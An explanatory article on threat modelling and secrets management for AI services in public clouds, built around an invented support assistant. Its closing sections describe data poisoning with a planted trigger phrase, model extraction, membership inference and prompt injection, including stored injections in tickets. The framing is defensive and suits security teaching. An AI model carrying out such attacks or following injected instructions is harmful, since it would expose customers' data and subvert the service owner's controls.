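# Threat modelling and secrets management for AI services in public clouds

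## What an AI service in a public cloud consists of

An AI service is an application that runs a machine-learning model or calls one over a network, such as a chatbot on a shop's website or a program that summarises medical notes. In a public cloud, the service runs on computers that its owner rents from a provider like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, alongside the provider's other customers. Its parts often belong to different organisations. One company writes the application, the cloud provider runs the computers, and a third company may have trained the model. The parts exchange requests over networks, and each has to check that the requests it receives are legitimate, usually by verifying a key or token sent with them.

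Two practices deal with the risks of this arrangement. Threat modelling means working out what a system consists of, what could go wrong with it and what to do about that. Secrets management means issuing, storing, replacing and cancelling keys and tokens. It is hard to protect keys sensibly without knowing what each one gives access to. A threat model that leaves out the keys also misses one of the most obvious ways into the system, since someone with a working key may be able to run the model at the owner's expense without doing anything else.

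A trained model consists largely of files of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies those files has the model. Inference means running the model on new input, called a prompt. The model endpoint is the network address that accepts prompts and returns outputs. Programs reach it through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies.

### Identities, permissions and secrets

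NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication roughly as verifying the identity of a user, program or device, often before letting it in. Authorisation is the separate decision about what that user or program may do. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, lets the owner of a new endpoint open it to members of the owner's organisation (the default), to anyone with a Hugging Face account, or to everyone with no check. The second setting, labelled "Authenticated", illustrates the difference because it verifies who is calling but admits anyone with an account.

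In a cloud, identity and access management (IAM) is the system that controls which identity may perform which action on which resource. A rule might let one program read one storage bucket (a named container for files) and do nothing else. Programs have their own identities, usually service accounts, which are accounts that belong to no person.

A credential is anything a person or program presents to prove who it is or what it may do. A secret is a credential or key that protects something only while others do not know it. A password is both. A disk encryption key is a secret, though nobody logs in with it, and a website's certificate is a credential that the site shows to every visitor. NIST warns in its digital identity *Glossary* that many of these terms lack a single consistent definition. For example, Anthropic's *Authentication*, the manual for programs that call its Claude models,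 uses "API key" for the fixed string that identifies an account, while Hugging Face calls much the same thing an access token.

### Who secures what

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. For Bedrock, its model service, Amazon Web Services (AWS) protects the infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for content, settings and account credentials, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Microsoft lists four things that customers remain responsible for whatever else they buy: data, endpoints (here meaning laptops and phones), accounts and access management. Access management includes keys, so if an employee pastes an API key into a public web page, the fault is the customer's. Under AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS handles incidents in the service itself and customers handle their own.

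An AI service adds a model layer to the responsibilities that the provider and customer divide. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, written for customers who run containers (programs packaged with everything they need) on Google's machines, separates infrastructure, model and application. The model layer covers the weights and the model's safety training. The provider is responsible for this layer if the model is managed, and the customer is responsible for it if the customer trained the model or runs it itself. The customer is always responsible for the application layer, and has to defend it against hostile text in prompts even when a managed model has its own safety filters.

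Microsoft divides the layers differently, into platform, application and usage, and advises customers to start with finished products because these leave them the least to secure. Microsoft benefits commercially from this advice, but it is sound for a company without security staff, provided the company remembers that it is still responsible for its own accounts and access rules.

### Four ways to run a model

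The simplest arrangement is to call the API of the company that developed the model. The developer runs the servers, stores the weights and secures both, while the customer has an account and a credential. At Anthropic, an API key can belong to a person or a service account, and it stops working when its owner leaves the organisation. An older type of key belongs to a workspace, a subdivision of the account, and can keep working after the employee who created it leaves. Anthropic tells customers to keep the key on their application's server, because anyone who opens a web page can read a key in its code.

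A stored key is no longer the only choice. Anthropic and OpenAI both let a program exchange an identity token from its own cloud for a short-lived token of theirs. (AWS's *Build AI agents that scale*, a guide for start-ups, still describes the direct Anthropic API as accepting keys only, which is out of date.)

With a managed model service, the customer reaches a developer's model through a cloud provider. The customer authenticates with its existing cloud account, so the IAM rules that control access to its storage can also control access to its models. In Bedrock, AWS copies each developer's model into accounts that only AWS operates, and the developer cannot see the logs or prompts there. Google's equivalent is Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which absorbed the older Vertex AI in April 2026 (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). Google also sells its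 Gemini models through a developer API, and Google Cloud's published comparison of the two fairly shows what a customer gains by moving to the managed platform. The developer API uses an API key and has no compliance certifications, while the managed platform authenticates service accounts through IAM, can keep data in a chosen region and supports compliance with audit standards such as SOC 2.

Microsoft's equivalent is Foundry, where the word "managed" can mislead. Customers can choose between two hosting options for Claude in Foundry, but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service in both, either on Microsoft's machines or on its own. AWS offers a similar product alongside Bedrock, called Claude Platform on AWS. Customers can sign in with AWS identities and pay through AWS, but Anthropic runs the service, and AWS excludes it from its own compliance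 audits. The company that bills a customer may therefore not be the one that handles the prompts.

The answer can also change within a single service. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic to use it. Securosis, a security analyst firm, objected that this removed the reason for using Bedrock. The terms have since changed. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts to the Fable models for up to 30 days and may have people review them, but shares nothing with Anthropic.

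Another of Securosis's complaints has held up better. One request changes the retention setting for a whole account in a region, so any program whose credential allows that request can change the setting for everyone. AWS lets an organisation forbid the change by policy, but the organisation has to write that policy itself.

Specialist inference platforms serve open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and models that customers bring themselves. The platform runs the servers, and the customer calls them with the platform's key or token. The customer can also give the platform credentials. Fireworks AI's *Custom Models* describes how a customer loads weights from an Amazon storage bucket by giving Fireworks a cloud access key that can read the bucket. With Microsoft's storage, the customer can avoid sharing a key by configuring its cloud to trust Fireworks's own identity.

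The contract determines how much such a platform sees and keeps. Fireworks AI promises not to store prompts to open models unless the customer opts in, and DigitalOcean states that a model's creator never receives prompts to the copy that DigitalOcean hosts. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* describes endpoints that have no public address and accept only private network connections. But Hugging Face also runs a routing service that passes requests to outside providers, each responsible for its own security, so a prompt may reach a company whose terms the customer has never read.

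The last way is to rent machines with graphics processors (GPUs), which do the model's arithmetic, and run an open-weight model on them. The cloud provider still looks after the hardware, but the customer is responsible for nearly everything that runs on it, and now issues the keys to the model as well as holding them.

vLLM is an open-source program for serving models, and its operator can set an API key that callers must present. vLLM's *Security* warns that the key covers only some of the server's addresses. Anyone who can reach the others can use them to run the model or control the server, so the operator also needs to put a firewall and a filtering proxy in front of it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an advisory from June, describes a flaw that let callers use even the covered addresses without the key. Every operator had to notice the advisory and update vLLM, a repair that the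 provider would have had to make in a managed service.

### The support assistant

Many real services mix these arrangements. An invented but ordinary example is the support assistant of a company that sells software subscriptions. Customers type questions into a web application that runs in a container. The application calls a managed model to write the answers and reads company documents from a storage bucket. It also sends each question to a second model, which sorts questions by topic and urgency. The company fine-tuned this second model, meaning it trained an existing open-weight model further on its own past tickets, and runs it on an outside inference platform. The assistant can also open a ticket in the company's ticket system when a person needs to step in.

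AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts AI projects into five scopes by how much of the model the customer owns. Its example of the third scope, an application built on someone else's model, is a support chatbot. The assistant falls partly in the fourth scope because it uses a fine-tuned model. This affects how sensitive the weights are, because AWS advises treating a tuned model as being as sensitive as the most sensitive data that went into it, and old support tickets contain many names and complaints.

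The assistant needs more credentials and secrets than its size suggests.

| Credential or secret | Who uses it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's session cookie | The customer's browser | That customer's conversations |
| Session-signing key | The application, to create and check cookies | Any customer's account, for whoever copies the key |
| Private key of the website's certificate | The web server | The ability to pose as the site |
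| Application's cloud identity | The application | The managed model, the document bucket and the secret store |
| Inference platform's API key | The application | The fine-tuned model |
| Ticket-system token | The application | The creation of tickets |
| Cloud access key for the weights | The inference platform | The bucket that holds the fine-tuned weights |
| Deployment credential | The company's build system | The power to replace the application's code |
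| Administrators' logins | Staff | The consoles where they can create or cancel most of the others |

The secret store is a cloud service that holds the signing key, the platform key and the ticket token, which keeps them out of the application's code. Google Cloud recommends this arrangement for API keys. The application still needs one credential to fetch these secrets, and here it uses its cloud identity.

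Suppose a customer asks why the company charged her twice in November. Her browser opens an encrypted connection, and the web server uses the certificate's private key to prove that it is the real site. The browser then sends her question with her session cookie. The application authenticates her by checking the cookie with the signing key, then authorises her request by looking up whether her subscription includes the assistant. The application had used its cloud identity to fetch its secrets from the store when it started up that morning.

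It sends her question to the inference platform with the API key for the platform. This moves her question from the company's cloud account to another firm's servers, crossing what threat modellers call a trust boundary. The platform checks the key and runs the fine-tuned model, which returns "billing, urgent".

Next the application reads the billing documents from the bucket with its cloud identity. IAM confirms that the application may read them, but it cannot check which customer is asking, because the request carries the application's identity and not hers. If the bucket also holds notes on other customers' accounts, the application can read those too. AWS points out that foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Claude) have no access control over the data they receive, so the application has to exclude whatever this customer should not see before it builds the prompt.

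The application then sends the question and the chosen documents to the managed model, again using its cloud identity, and IAM checks that the application may call that model. The model returns a draft answer and a request to open a ticket. The model holds no credentials, so ordinary code in the application reads the request, checks whether to allow it and calls the ticket system with the ticket token. The ticket system can identify only the assistant's account, so the ticket names the customer only if the application adds her name. The application returns the answer to her browser over the same encrypted connection.

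She supplied only the cookie, and the company's systems supplied the other credentials. Her request did not use three of the credentials in the table: the deployment credential, the administrators' logins and the cloud access key for the weights. The platform may have needed the access key only once, to load the model, but the key still gives access to the bucket until someone revokes it.

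## How a threat model is built

A threat model is a structured account of a system, the threats to it and the response to them. It may be a long document, or a photograph of a whiteboard plus a list of tasks. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes the goal of threat modelling as identifying threats, assessing their risk, proposing countermeasures and following up on whether they are carried out. A threat here is something an attacker might do, such as copying the support assistant's session-signing key and logging in as its customers.

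A risk assessment estimates how likely various losses are and how much they would cost. It can cover a whole company, including fires and lawsuits, without describing how the company's software works. Most threat models include a small risk assessment when the team decides what to fix first.

A threat model can expose a problem even where no component has a flaw. In the support assistant, IAM works as intended when it lets the application read every customer's notes, but that access is still a threat. A list of vulnerabilities would not include it, because such a list records known flaws in particular software, such as the vLLM flaw that let callers in without a key.

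In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break into a running system. A successful break-in is stronger evidence of a weakness than a threat model, but the test needs a finished system, and by then changes are expensive. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling*, a guide from a consultancy that teaches the method, contrasts starting from the architecture with responding to "random" issues from such tests. The two methods can be combined, since testers can use a threat model to decide where to attack first.

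In machine-learning papers, "threat model" has a narrower meaning. It covers only what the researchers assume the attacker knows and can do, for example that the attacker can send prompts and read outputs but cannot see the weights. Readers need these assumptions to interpret the experiment, but this kind of threat model does not describe a system or propose countermeasures. A defence that works when the attacker cannot see the weights may fail once someone has copied them.

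### The four questions

Most current threat modelling methods follow four questions by Adam Shostack. Shostack (2024) explains their wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

Threat modelling starts with the question "What are we working on?" Some people ask "What are we building?" instead, but Shostack objects that this leads a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. A team adding the ticket feature to the support assistant could model that feature alone. However, a narrow scope can miss threats that arise only when parts interact. Shostack knows this, but argues that widening the scope further and further produces fewer findings that anyone can act on. For an AI service that spans several companies, at least one broad analysis seems worthwhile.

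The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, so that people without security training can answer it and nobody has to argue about what counts as a threat.

The question "What are we going to do about it?" has four possible answers. The team can mitigate a risk (make it less likely or less harmful), eliminate it by removing whatever causes it, accept it, or transfer it, for example to an insurer. Shostack illustrates elimination with a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. If the company never looks at the pictures again, it is better off not collecting them than securing them.

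The last question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check that the team had drawn a diagram, found some threats and filed them as tasks. Shostack now also asks people whether they would do the exercise again.

### Drawing the system

Teams usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the team's control, processes are running programs, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows are the arrows between them. The team then draws trust boundaries, which are lines where data or requests pass between parties that trust each other to different degrees. Many threats occur at these boundaries because the receiver has to decide whether to trust what arrives.

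People drawing a diagram also have to specify where the attacker is in the system. *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), from Shostack + Friends Blog, discusses a Microsoft example in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model misreads a normal scan. After sketching the clinic's system, Shostack saw that the attacker would need permission to write to its image store, though the attack supposedly required no special privileges.

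A threat model also depends on how much the analyst can see and change. In a paper on power in threat modelling, Shostack distinguishes people who create a system from outsiders who study it with less information and fewer choices. A company that rents a managed AI model is in both positions, because it can redesign its own application but sees the model only from outside. The model therefore goes on the diagram as an external entity.

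The support assistant's diagram has two processes, the web application and the build system that deploys its code. Both are in the company's cloud account, which also contains three data stores: the document bucket, the secret store and the bucket with the fine-tuned weights. The diagram also shows five external entities: customers, developers, the managed model service, the inference platform and the ticket system, which another team in the company runs. Twelve data flows connect all these elements.

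| Data flow | What travels | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to application, and back | Question and session cookie; answer | Public internet and company |
| Secret store to application | Signing key, platform key, ticket token | None |
| Document bucket to application | Company documents | None |
| Application to inference platform, and back | Question and platform key; topic and urgency | Company and platform |
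| Application to managed model, and back | Question and documents; draft answer and ticket request | Company and model service |
| Application to ticket system | Ticket and token | Two teams in the company |
| Weights bucket to inference platform | Model weights | Company and platform |
| Developers to build system | Code | Staff laptops and cloud account |
| Build system to application | New version of the application | None |

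The managed model's output depends partly on what the customer typed, so the application should trust that output no more than it trusts the customer.

### Finding threats with STRIDE

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is the best-known aid for the second question. Its name comes from the initials of six categories of threat. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes how an analyst applies it. She first lists her assumptions, such as whether the connections use encryption. She then checks each element in the diagram against the categories that apply to its type: all six for a process; spoofing and repudiation for an external entity; and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for a data store or data flow. For each combination of element and category, Microsoft's reference book supplies a checklist of concrete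 threats, and she discards those that her assumptions rule out.

The support assistant is a small system, but this procedure gives 67 combinations of element and category, more than half of them from data flows. Analysts usually shorten the work by treating similar elements as one. A first pass might produce the following threats.

Spoofing means posing as another user or program. Someone who copies the session-signing key can forge a cookie for any customer. Someone who finds the inference platform's API key, perhaps in code that a developer published by mistake, can pose as the application and run the model at the company's expense.

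Tampering means changing data or code without permission. A thief with the deployment credential could install a version of the application that copies every conversation. Someone could also edit a billing document so that the assistant gives customers the wrong bank details.

Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. Every request reaches the ticket system under the assistant's account, so a customer who asked the assistant to cancel her subscription could later deny it, and the company might have no record that she asked.

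Information disclosure means someone sees information they should not. The application might fetch notes on another customer's account, and the model might include them in its answer. Anyone who obtains the inference platform's cloud access key can copy the fine-tuned weights.

Denial of service means making something unavailable to the people who need it. A script that sends thousands of long questions could use up the company's quota for the managed model, and real customers would then get error messages.

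Elevation of privilege means gaining permissions one should not have. A customer could attempt this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in a question. The model might then request a ticket in another customer's name. The application has permission to open tickets for anyone, so without a check it would open this one.

Some threats fit more than one category. In Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a security researcher models a small service that recognises photographs of huskies. He files one threat, a change to the stored model, under four categories, and he puts attacks that fool the classifier under spoofing in the main text but under tampering in the appendix. The overlap does little harm, because the categories are there to remind people of threats they might miss. He remarks that people often forget repudiation, and listing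 it among six headings makes that less likely.

A threat description should also be useful to whoever has to fix the problem. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti ask for descriptions that fit the specific system, explain why the threat matters, and name the design flaw and a remedy. A description such as "An attacker may steal secrets" does none of these things.

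### Other places to start

STRIDE starts from the software. A team can instead start from assets, listing what is valuable (customer data, weights, the model budget) and asking how it could lose each one. Or it can start from attackers, such as a thief who resells model access or an employee with a grudge, and ask what each would try. Asset lists tend to leave out things that nobody values for their own sake, like the deployment credential, and attacker lists depend on the team's imagination. Starting from the software avoids both problems because the team knows its own software, but it identifies many threats that no real attacker would bother with.

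*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares three such approaches on a real system similar to the support assistant. The system uses OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud to read customers' emails and attachments and write market reports. One method is organised around assets, another around attacks, and the third is a software tool that combines assets with attack scenarios. The researchers then checked the results against a well-known list of ten risks for applications built on language models.

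The asset-based method missed prompt injection, which the other two methods found in every part of the system that used a model. None of the three found threats from compromised suppliers or from giving the model too much power to act. All three began with a data-flow diagram, so the gaps came mostly from each method's instructions on what to look for. The comparison covered only one system, and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which risks. Even so, a team that uses a single method should not assume a threat is absent because the method did not find it.

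An attack tree breaks one threat down in more depth. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below show ways to reach it. Some branches are alternatives, while others are steps that are all required. For the goal "run the fine-tuned model at the company's expense", one branch is to obtain the platform's API key and another is to send questions through the assistant as an ordinary customer. The key might come from published code, a developer's laptop or the secret store. To get it from the secret store, the attacker first needs the application's cloud identity.

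If the analyst estimates what each step would cost the attacker, she can work up the tree to find the cost of the whole attack. Where steps are alternatives, she takes the cheapest, and where all are necessary, she adds their costs. If the key is in published code, that branch costs almost nothing, so better protection for the secret store does not change the cost at the top of the tree. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment in which 63 students compared attack trees with another brainstorming technique. Attack trees appeared to produce more threats, but the experimenters did not assess whether the threats were correct.

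### Ranking the threats

Few teams can fix everything, so they rank the threats. One simple way is to multiply the chance that a threat occurs in a given year by what it would cost, which gives an expected yearly loss. The figures below are invented, like the company, but a real team would also have to start from guesses.

| Threat | Category | Chance per year | Cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
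| Answer reveals another customer's notes | Information disclosure | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Thief replaces the application's code | Tampering | 2% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Thief copies the fine-tuned weights | Information disclosure | 5% | $300,000 | $15,000 |
| Thief forges customers' cookies | Spoofing | 2% | $600,000 | $12,000 |
| Stranger uses the platform's API key | Spoofing | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 |
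| Flood of questions stops the assistant | Denial of service | 50% | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Someone alters a billing document | Tampering | 1% | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| Customer opens a ticket in another's name | Elevation of privilege | 25% | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Customer denies a cancellation | Repudiation | 40% | $1,000 | $400 |

The order of the top two threats depends on the guessed probabilities. The threat of revealing another customer's notes falls to second place if its chance is 10% rather than 30%, and the threat of a thief replacing the code rises to first by a wide margin if its chance is 5% rather than 2%. Their order is therefore not worth debating, but both belong at the top.

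Many teams rate threats with a standard severity score instead of an amount of money. These scores also depend on the setting. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, scores the threat of an attacker wasting the system's paid model usage. The score is higher if the attacker needs no privileges than if they need high privileges. A team that uses someone else's score therefore also accepts the assumptions behind it.

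### Choosing countermeasures

The company can eliminate the first threat by moving customers' notes to a separate bucket that the application's identity cannot read. The assistant could then no longer use a customer's own notes to answer her. Filtering the notes by customer would keep that feature, but a single bug in the filter would bring the threat back.

The company can guard against replacement of the code by requiring a second developer to approve each release. It can protect the weights by revoking the platform's access key as soon as the platform has loaded the model and issuing another when there is a new version, which takes a few minutes. It can also log every read of the secret store to detect if anything other than the application fetches the signing key.

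A spending limit of $2,000 on the inference platform would cut the expected loss from a stolen API key from $10,000 to $400. It would also create a new threat, since a thief who used up the limit would stop the model from sorting real customers' questions. The application therefore has to work without the sorting model, perhaps by treating every question as ordinary. Limiting how many questions each customer can ask slows down floods, though an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

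One fix addresses the two lowest-ranked threats, which are that someone opens a ticket in another customer's name and that the company has no record of who asked for what. The application takes the customer's name from her session, never from the model's output, and writes it into every ticket. This takes only a few lines of code, so it is worth doing on the first day even though the ranking puts it last.

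The team might reasonably accept the risk of an altered billing document if only two employees can edit the bucket. Embrace The Red accepted the risk that someone might copy the husky model, because he would have published it if not for a limit on upload size. He also left an API key for image search unencrypted in a file because he judged it a low-value asset, but doing the same with a key to an expensive model would be a mistake.

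### Checking the result

A good way to find missing threats is to compare the list with a document drawn up separately, such as the company's table of credentials. The table lists nine credentials, and the threats above involve only some of them. The most serious omission is the administrators' logins. They were missed because the diagram followed a customer's question through the system, and administrators play no part in answering one. Someone who tricks an administrator into giving up a login can create or cancel most of the other credentials. At a 4% yearly chance and a cost of $2 million, this threat has an expected yearly loss of $80,000, which puts it first in the ranking. The obvious countermeasure is to have administrators log in with physical security keys, which a fake login page cannot capture.

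*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, reports an experiment with 98 participants. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, its findings suggest that written descriptions of the system and its threats sometimes help more than a diagram in judging whether a threat analysis is complete.

### How well people do it

Microsoft had published no figures on STRIDE's effectiveness when Scandariato and colleagues studied it with 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. The teams had lectures on STRIDE, about 50 pages of documentation and about ten days, and their grades depended partly on the work. Two of the researchers then judged every threat the teams reported.

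On average, 81% of the threats the teams reported were correct (the precision), but they found only 36% of the threats they should have found (the recall). They identified 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 counting the time spent writing them up. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their precision was 76%, their recall was 31%, and the rate fell to 0.5 threats per hour, although with so few teams the fall may be due to chance.

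Recall here is the share of entries in Microsoft's checklists that applied to the system and that the students found. Some of the entries they missed may hardly matter, so the low figure does not show how many serious attacks they would have failed to prevent. The students were also beginners. The study had no comparison group working without STRIDE, so it cannot show that STRIDE works better than unstructured discussion.

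There is weak evidence from the third year that STRIDE helps. Before using it, the teams had to write requirements for logins and permissions, and all of them assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess credentials, expiring sessions, protection for credentials in transit and monitoring of suspicious logins. The researchers call these observations preliminary, and the teams had also spent much longer with the system by then, which may explain part of the improvement.

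### Language models as analysts

A language model can draft a threat model in minutes. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2025, with scores ranging from poor to excellent, largely because the tests measure different things.

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud and compared their output with threat models by human experts. The best models matched more than 95% of the experts' STRIDE categories, but less than 40% of the codes for specific weaknesses. The first figure means little, because a model that names all six STRIDE categories every time will never miss one. The second figure is closer to what a developer needs to know.

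LLM tools have also fallen short of human analysts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric logins. The tools did poorly overall, and worst on the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, which covered 24 systems and 745 known threats, reached the milder conclusion that LLM drafts help testers see key risks earlier but lack the depth and reliability of expert work.

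Experts are an imperfect standard, though, because they disagree and miss things too. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used two practice applications built with deliberate flaws. They gave diagrams and descriptions of the applications, but not the lists of flaws, to their own tool, which runs on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which uses fixed rules. The GPT-5 tool covered 65 of the 70 known flaws and Microsoft's covered 39. In one of the applications, a mock bank, the GPT-5 tool covered all ten flaws in the AI customer support feature, while Microsoft's covered none.

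This is the most encouraging result so far, and a good reason for a service like the support assistant not to rely on the older tool alone. But the comparison favoured the winning tool. The researchers were testing their own tool, and its total includes the merged results of two runs for the bank. They also did not count false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 100%. GPT-5's training data may also have included the applications, although the researchers renamed them to make them harder to recognise.

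Results from more specialised fields are weaker. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable. *GARAGE* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on drawing up attack paths for vehicles, and scored the results out of 100 against handmade graphs. The proprietary models averaged 59 and the open-weight models 39. The task was hard by design, since the models had reference material only on attacks against other vehicles.

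Developers have since replaced all the leading models in these tests, so the scores probably understate what a team could get today. It makes sense for a team to write its own list of threats first, then have a model draft more and check each addition. If the model drafts first, people may simply edit its list.

### The dependence on the analyst

The most serious objection to threat modelling is that its results depend heavily on who does it. The ten student teams reported between 8 and 53 correct threats. Some of that spread arose because they chose different parts of the system, but three teams chose the same part and found 15, 38 and 53. The team that found 53 had drawn the smallest diagram. The number of threats also did not rise with the hours a team spent. If two competent groups can produce such different lists, a customer or an auditor probably learns little from being told that a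 company "has a threat model".

Combining several analysts' findings reduces the number of missed threats, but by less than it would if their oversights were independent. With independent oversights, three teams that each found 36% of the threats would together find about 74%. Real oversights are not independent. In the test by Adamov and colleagues, two set-ups of the GPT-5 tool missed 9 and 11 of the mock bank's 63 flaws, and their merged list still missed 5, compared with the fewer than 2 expected if the misses were independent. Combining probably helps more when the analysts have different backgrounds.

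Another response is to automate the search for threats, because a tool with fixed rules gives the same answer whoever runs it. Embrace The Red describes running Microsoft's tool on the husky service, which produced 96 proposed threats. It calls the list thorough but repetitive, and notes that engineers often complain about the noise. Automation only moves the judgement to a later stage, since someone still has to decide which of the 96 threats matter.

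Shostack suggests judging threat modelling by whether, over time, the team redoes less work and penetration tests and incident reports reveal fewer or milder problems. This seems the right standard for a company that models its own systems, but it is less useful to an outsider, who would do better to ask for the diagram and the list of accepted risks than for a yes-or-no answer.

Even an incomplete list of threats can show a team something it would have missed. Seven developers of the email system read the report by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues and consistently picked prompt injection, poisoned data and leaks of sensitive information as its most valuable findings. One said of data leaking through cloud APIs, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

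## What machine learning adds to a threat model

Most attacks on ordinary software need a flaw in the code or a stolen credential, but an attacker can make a model misbehave without either, because its behaviour depends on the data it learned from and the text it reads. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi call attacks on a model's training or answers adversarial, and more familiar attacks conventional. Copying a model file through a flaw in a server is conventional, while rebuilding the model by questioning it thousands of times is adversarial. An attacker may need both, for instance to bypass a server's limit on questions per user and then rebuild the model. A company that leaves one kind to its security engineers and the other to its data scientists could miss attacks that combine them.

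### The new assets

An AI service adds at least five assets to the usual list. One is the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation, such as which topics to avoid.

| Asset | Theft | Alteration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone else has the model and can study it for weaknesses | Wrong answers, perhaps only to inputs the attacker chose | An outage until the company restores a copy or trains again |
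| Training and fine-tuning data | Exposure of whatever the data contains, such as customers' complaints | A model that learns what the attacker wants | The company cannot retrain the model or investigate its errors |
| System prompt | Outsiders learn the assistant's rules | Every conversation follows the attacker's rules | Little, if the company keeps a copy with its code |
| Stored conversations | Exposure of customers' private affairs | False evidence in a dispute | No record of what an attacker did |
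| Paid inference capacity | A bill for a stranger's use | A changed limit or a switch to a dearer model | Error messages for real customers |

Revoking a stolen key stops a thief from using paid capacity, but the operator cannot undo the theft of model weights. Tampering with the model may be the hardest of these attacks to notice, because a model with a few planted errors still answers nearly every question correctly.

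### Attacks through data and questions

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to bring its outputs closer to the answers in a set of examples. Planted examples affect the weights in the same way as honest ones, so anyone who can add or relabel examples has some influence over the model. Using that influence to attack the model is called data poisoning. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a supplement to Microsoft's threat modelling guidance, separates targeted poisoning from attempts to ruin a whole dataset. In a targeted attack, someone might submit an antivirus program as malware until a detector learns to block it. The paper's example of the other kind is a company that trains on oil prices from a trusted website. An attacker who breaks into the site can corrupt the company's model without breaching the company's own systems.

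The support assistant's sorting model learned from tickets that customers wrote. Suppose someone sends dozens of tickets that describe real emergencies and all contain the same odd phrase. Staff correctly mark them urgent, and the next version of the model may learn that the phrase means "urgent". If it does, anyone who knows the phrase can jump the queue. To fix this, the company has to find the planted tickets and retrain the model, since changing passwords does not help.

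In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a second model on the pairs until it gives much the same answers. The attacker can copy the model's behaviour this way without access to the weights file. A confidence score ("billing, 83%") reveals more than a label alone, so Marshall and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether the model returns raw scores.

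Customers of the support assistant never see the sorting model's labels, so extracting the model through the website is difficult. However, someone with the inference platform's API key sees every label. The $50,000 estimate for a stolen platform key counted only the usage bill, so it was too low if a thief could also extract a working copy of the model. The $2,000 spending limit also helps limit extraction, but it still allows a great many queries to a small sorting model.

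Attackers can learn about training data by querying a model. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training set, often by using the model's confidence, since models are more confident about examples they have seen. Model inversion means reconstructing private data, for example by adjusting an input to maximise the model's confidence in a chosen answer. Language models can also repeat rare passages they memorised.

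Marshall and colleagues class membership inference as a privacy issue, not a security issue. Its seriousness depends on what membership reveals. Finding someone's record in the sorting model's training data reveals that she once contacted a software company, while finding it in a cancer clinic's training data could reveal a diagnosis. For inversion, they recommend strict access control, limits on the number of queries, and outputs that contain only what the caller needs. For membership inference, they point to differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model.

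### Prompt injection

A language model processes its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. In the support assistant, that sequence contains the system prompt, the company's documents and the customer's question. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. But this priority is a learned tendency, and nothing enforces it the way IAM enforces permissions. The model may therefore follow text in a question or document that reads like an instruction.

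Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data.

Someone other than the person using the assistant can attack it. If the application reads old tickets to answer new questions, instructions in one customer's ticket can enter another customer's conversation. Invicti, a security vendor, warns that an injection stored in a document collection or a model's long-term memory affects every later session that reads it. It also describes hiding instructions in images, audio or video as an increasingly practical and mostly undefended method of attack.

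This makes the trust boundary hard to locate. At an ordinary boundary, the receiver can treat input according to its source, but a model cannot reliably do that with text inside the prompt. The practical answer is to draw one boundary where text enters the prompt and another where ordinary code acts on the output, and to trust the output no more than the least trusted text in the prompt. Once the application adds other people's tickets to the prompt, the output should be trusted no more than the most hostile of those tickets.

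Model training and input filters stop many injections, so they provide a weak boundary inside the prompt. A team should count the lower chance of a successful attack when it ranks threats, but it should not rely on training or filters to protect anything that it would normally protect with a permission check.

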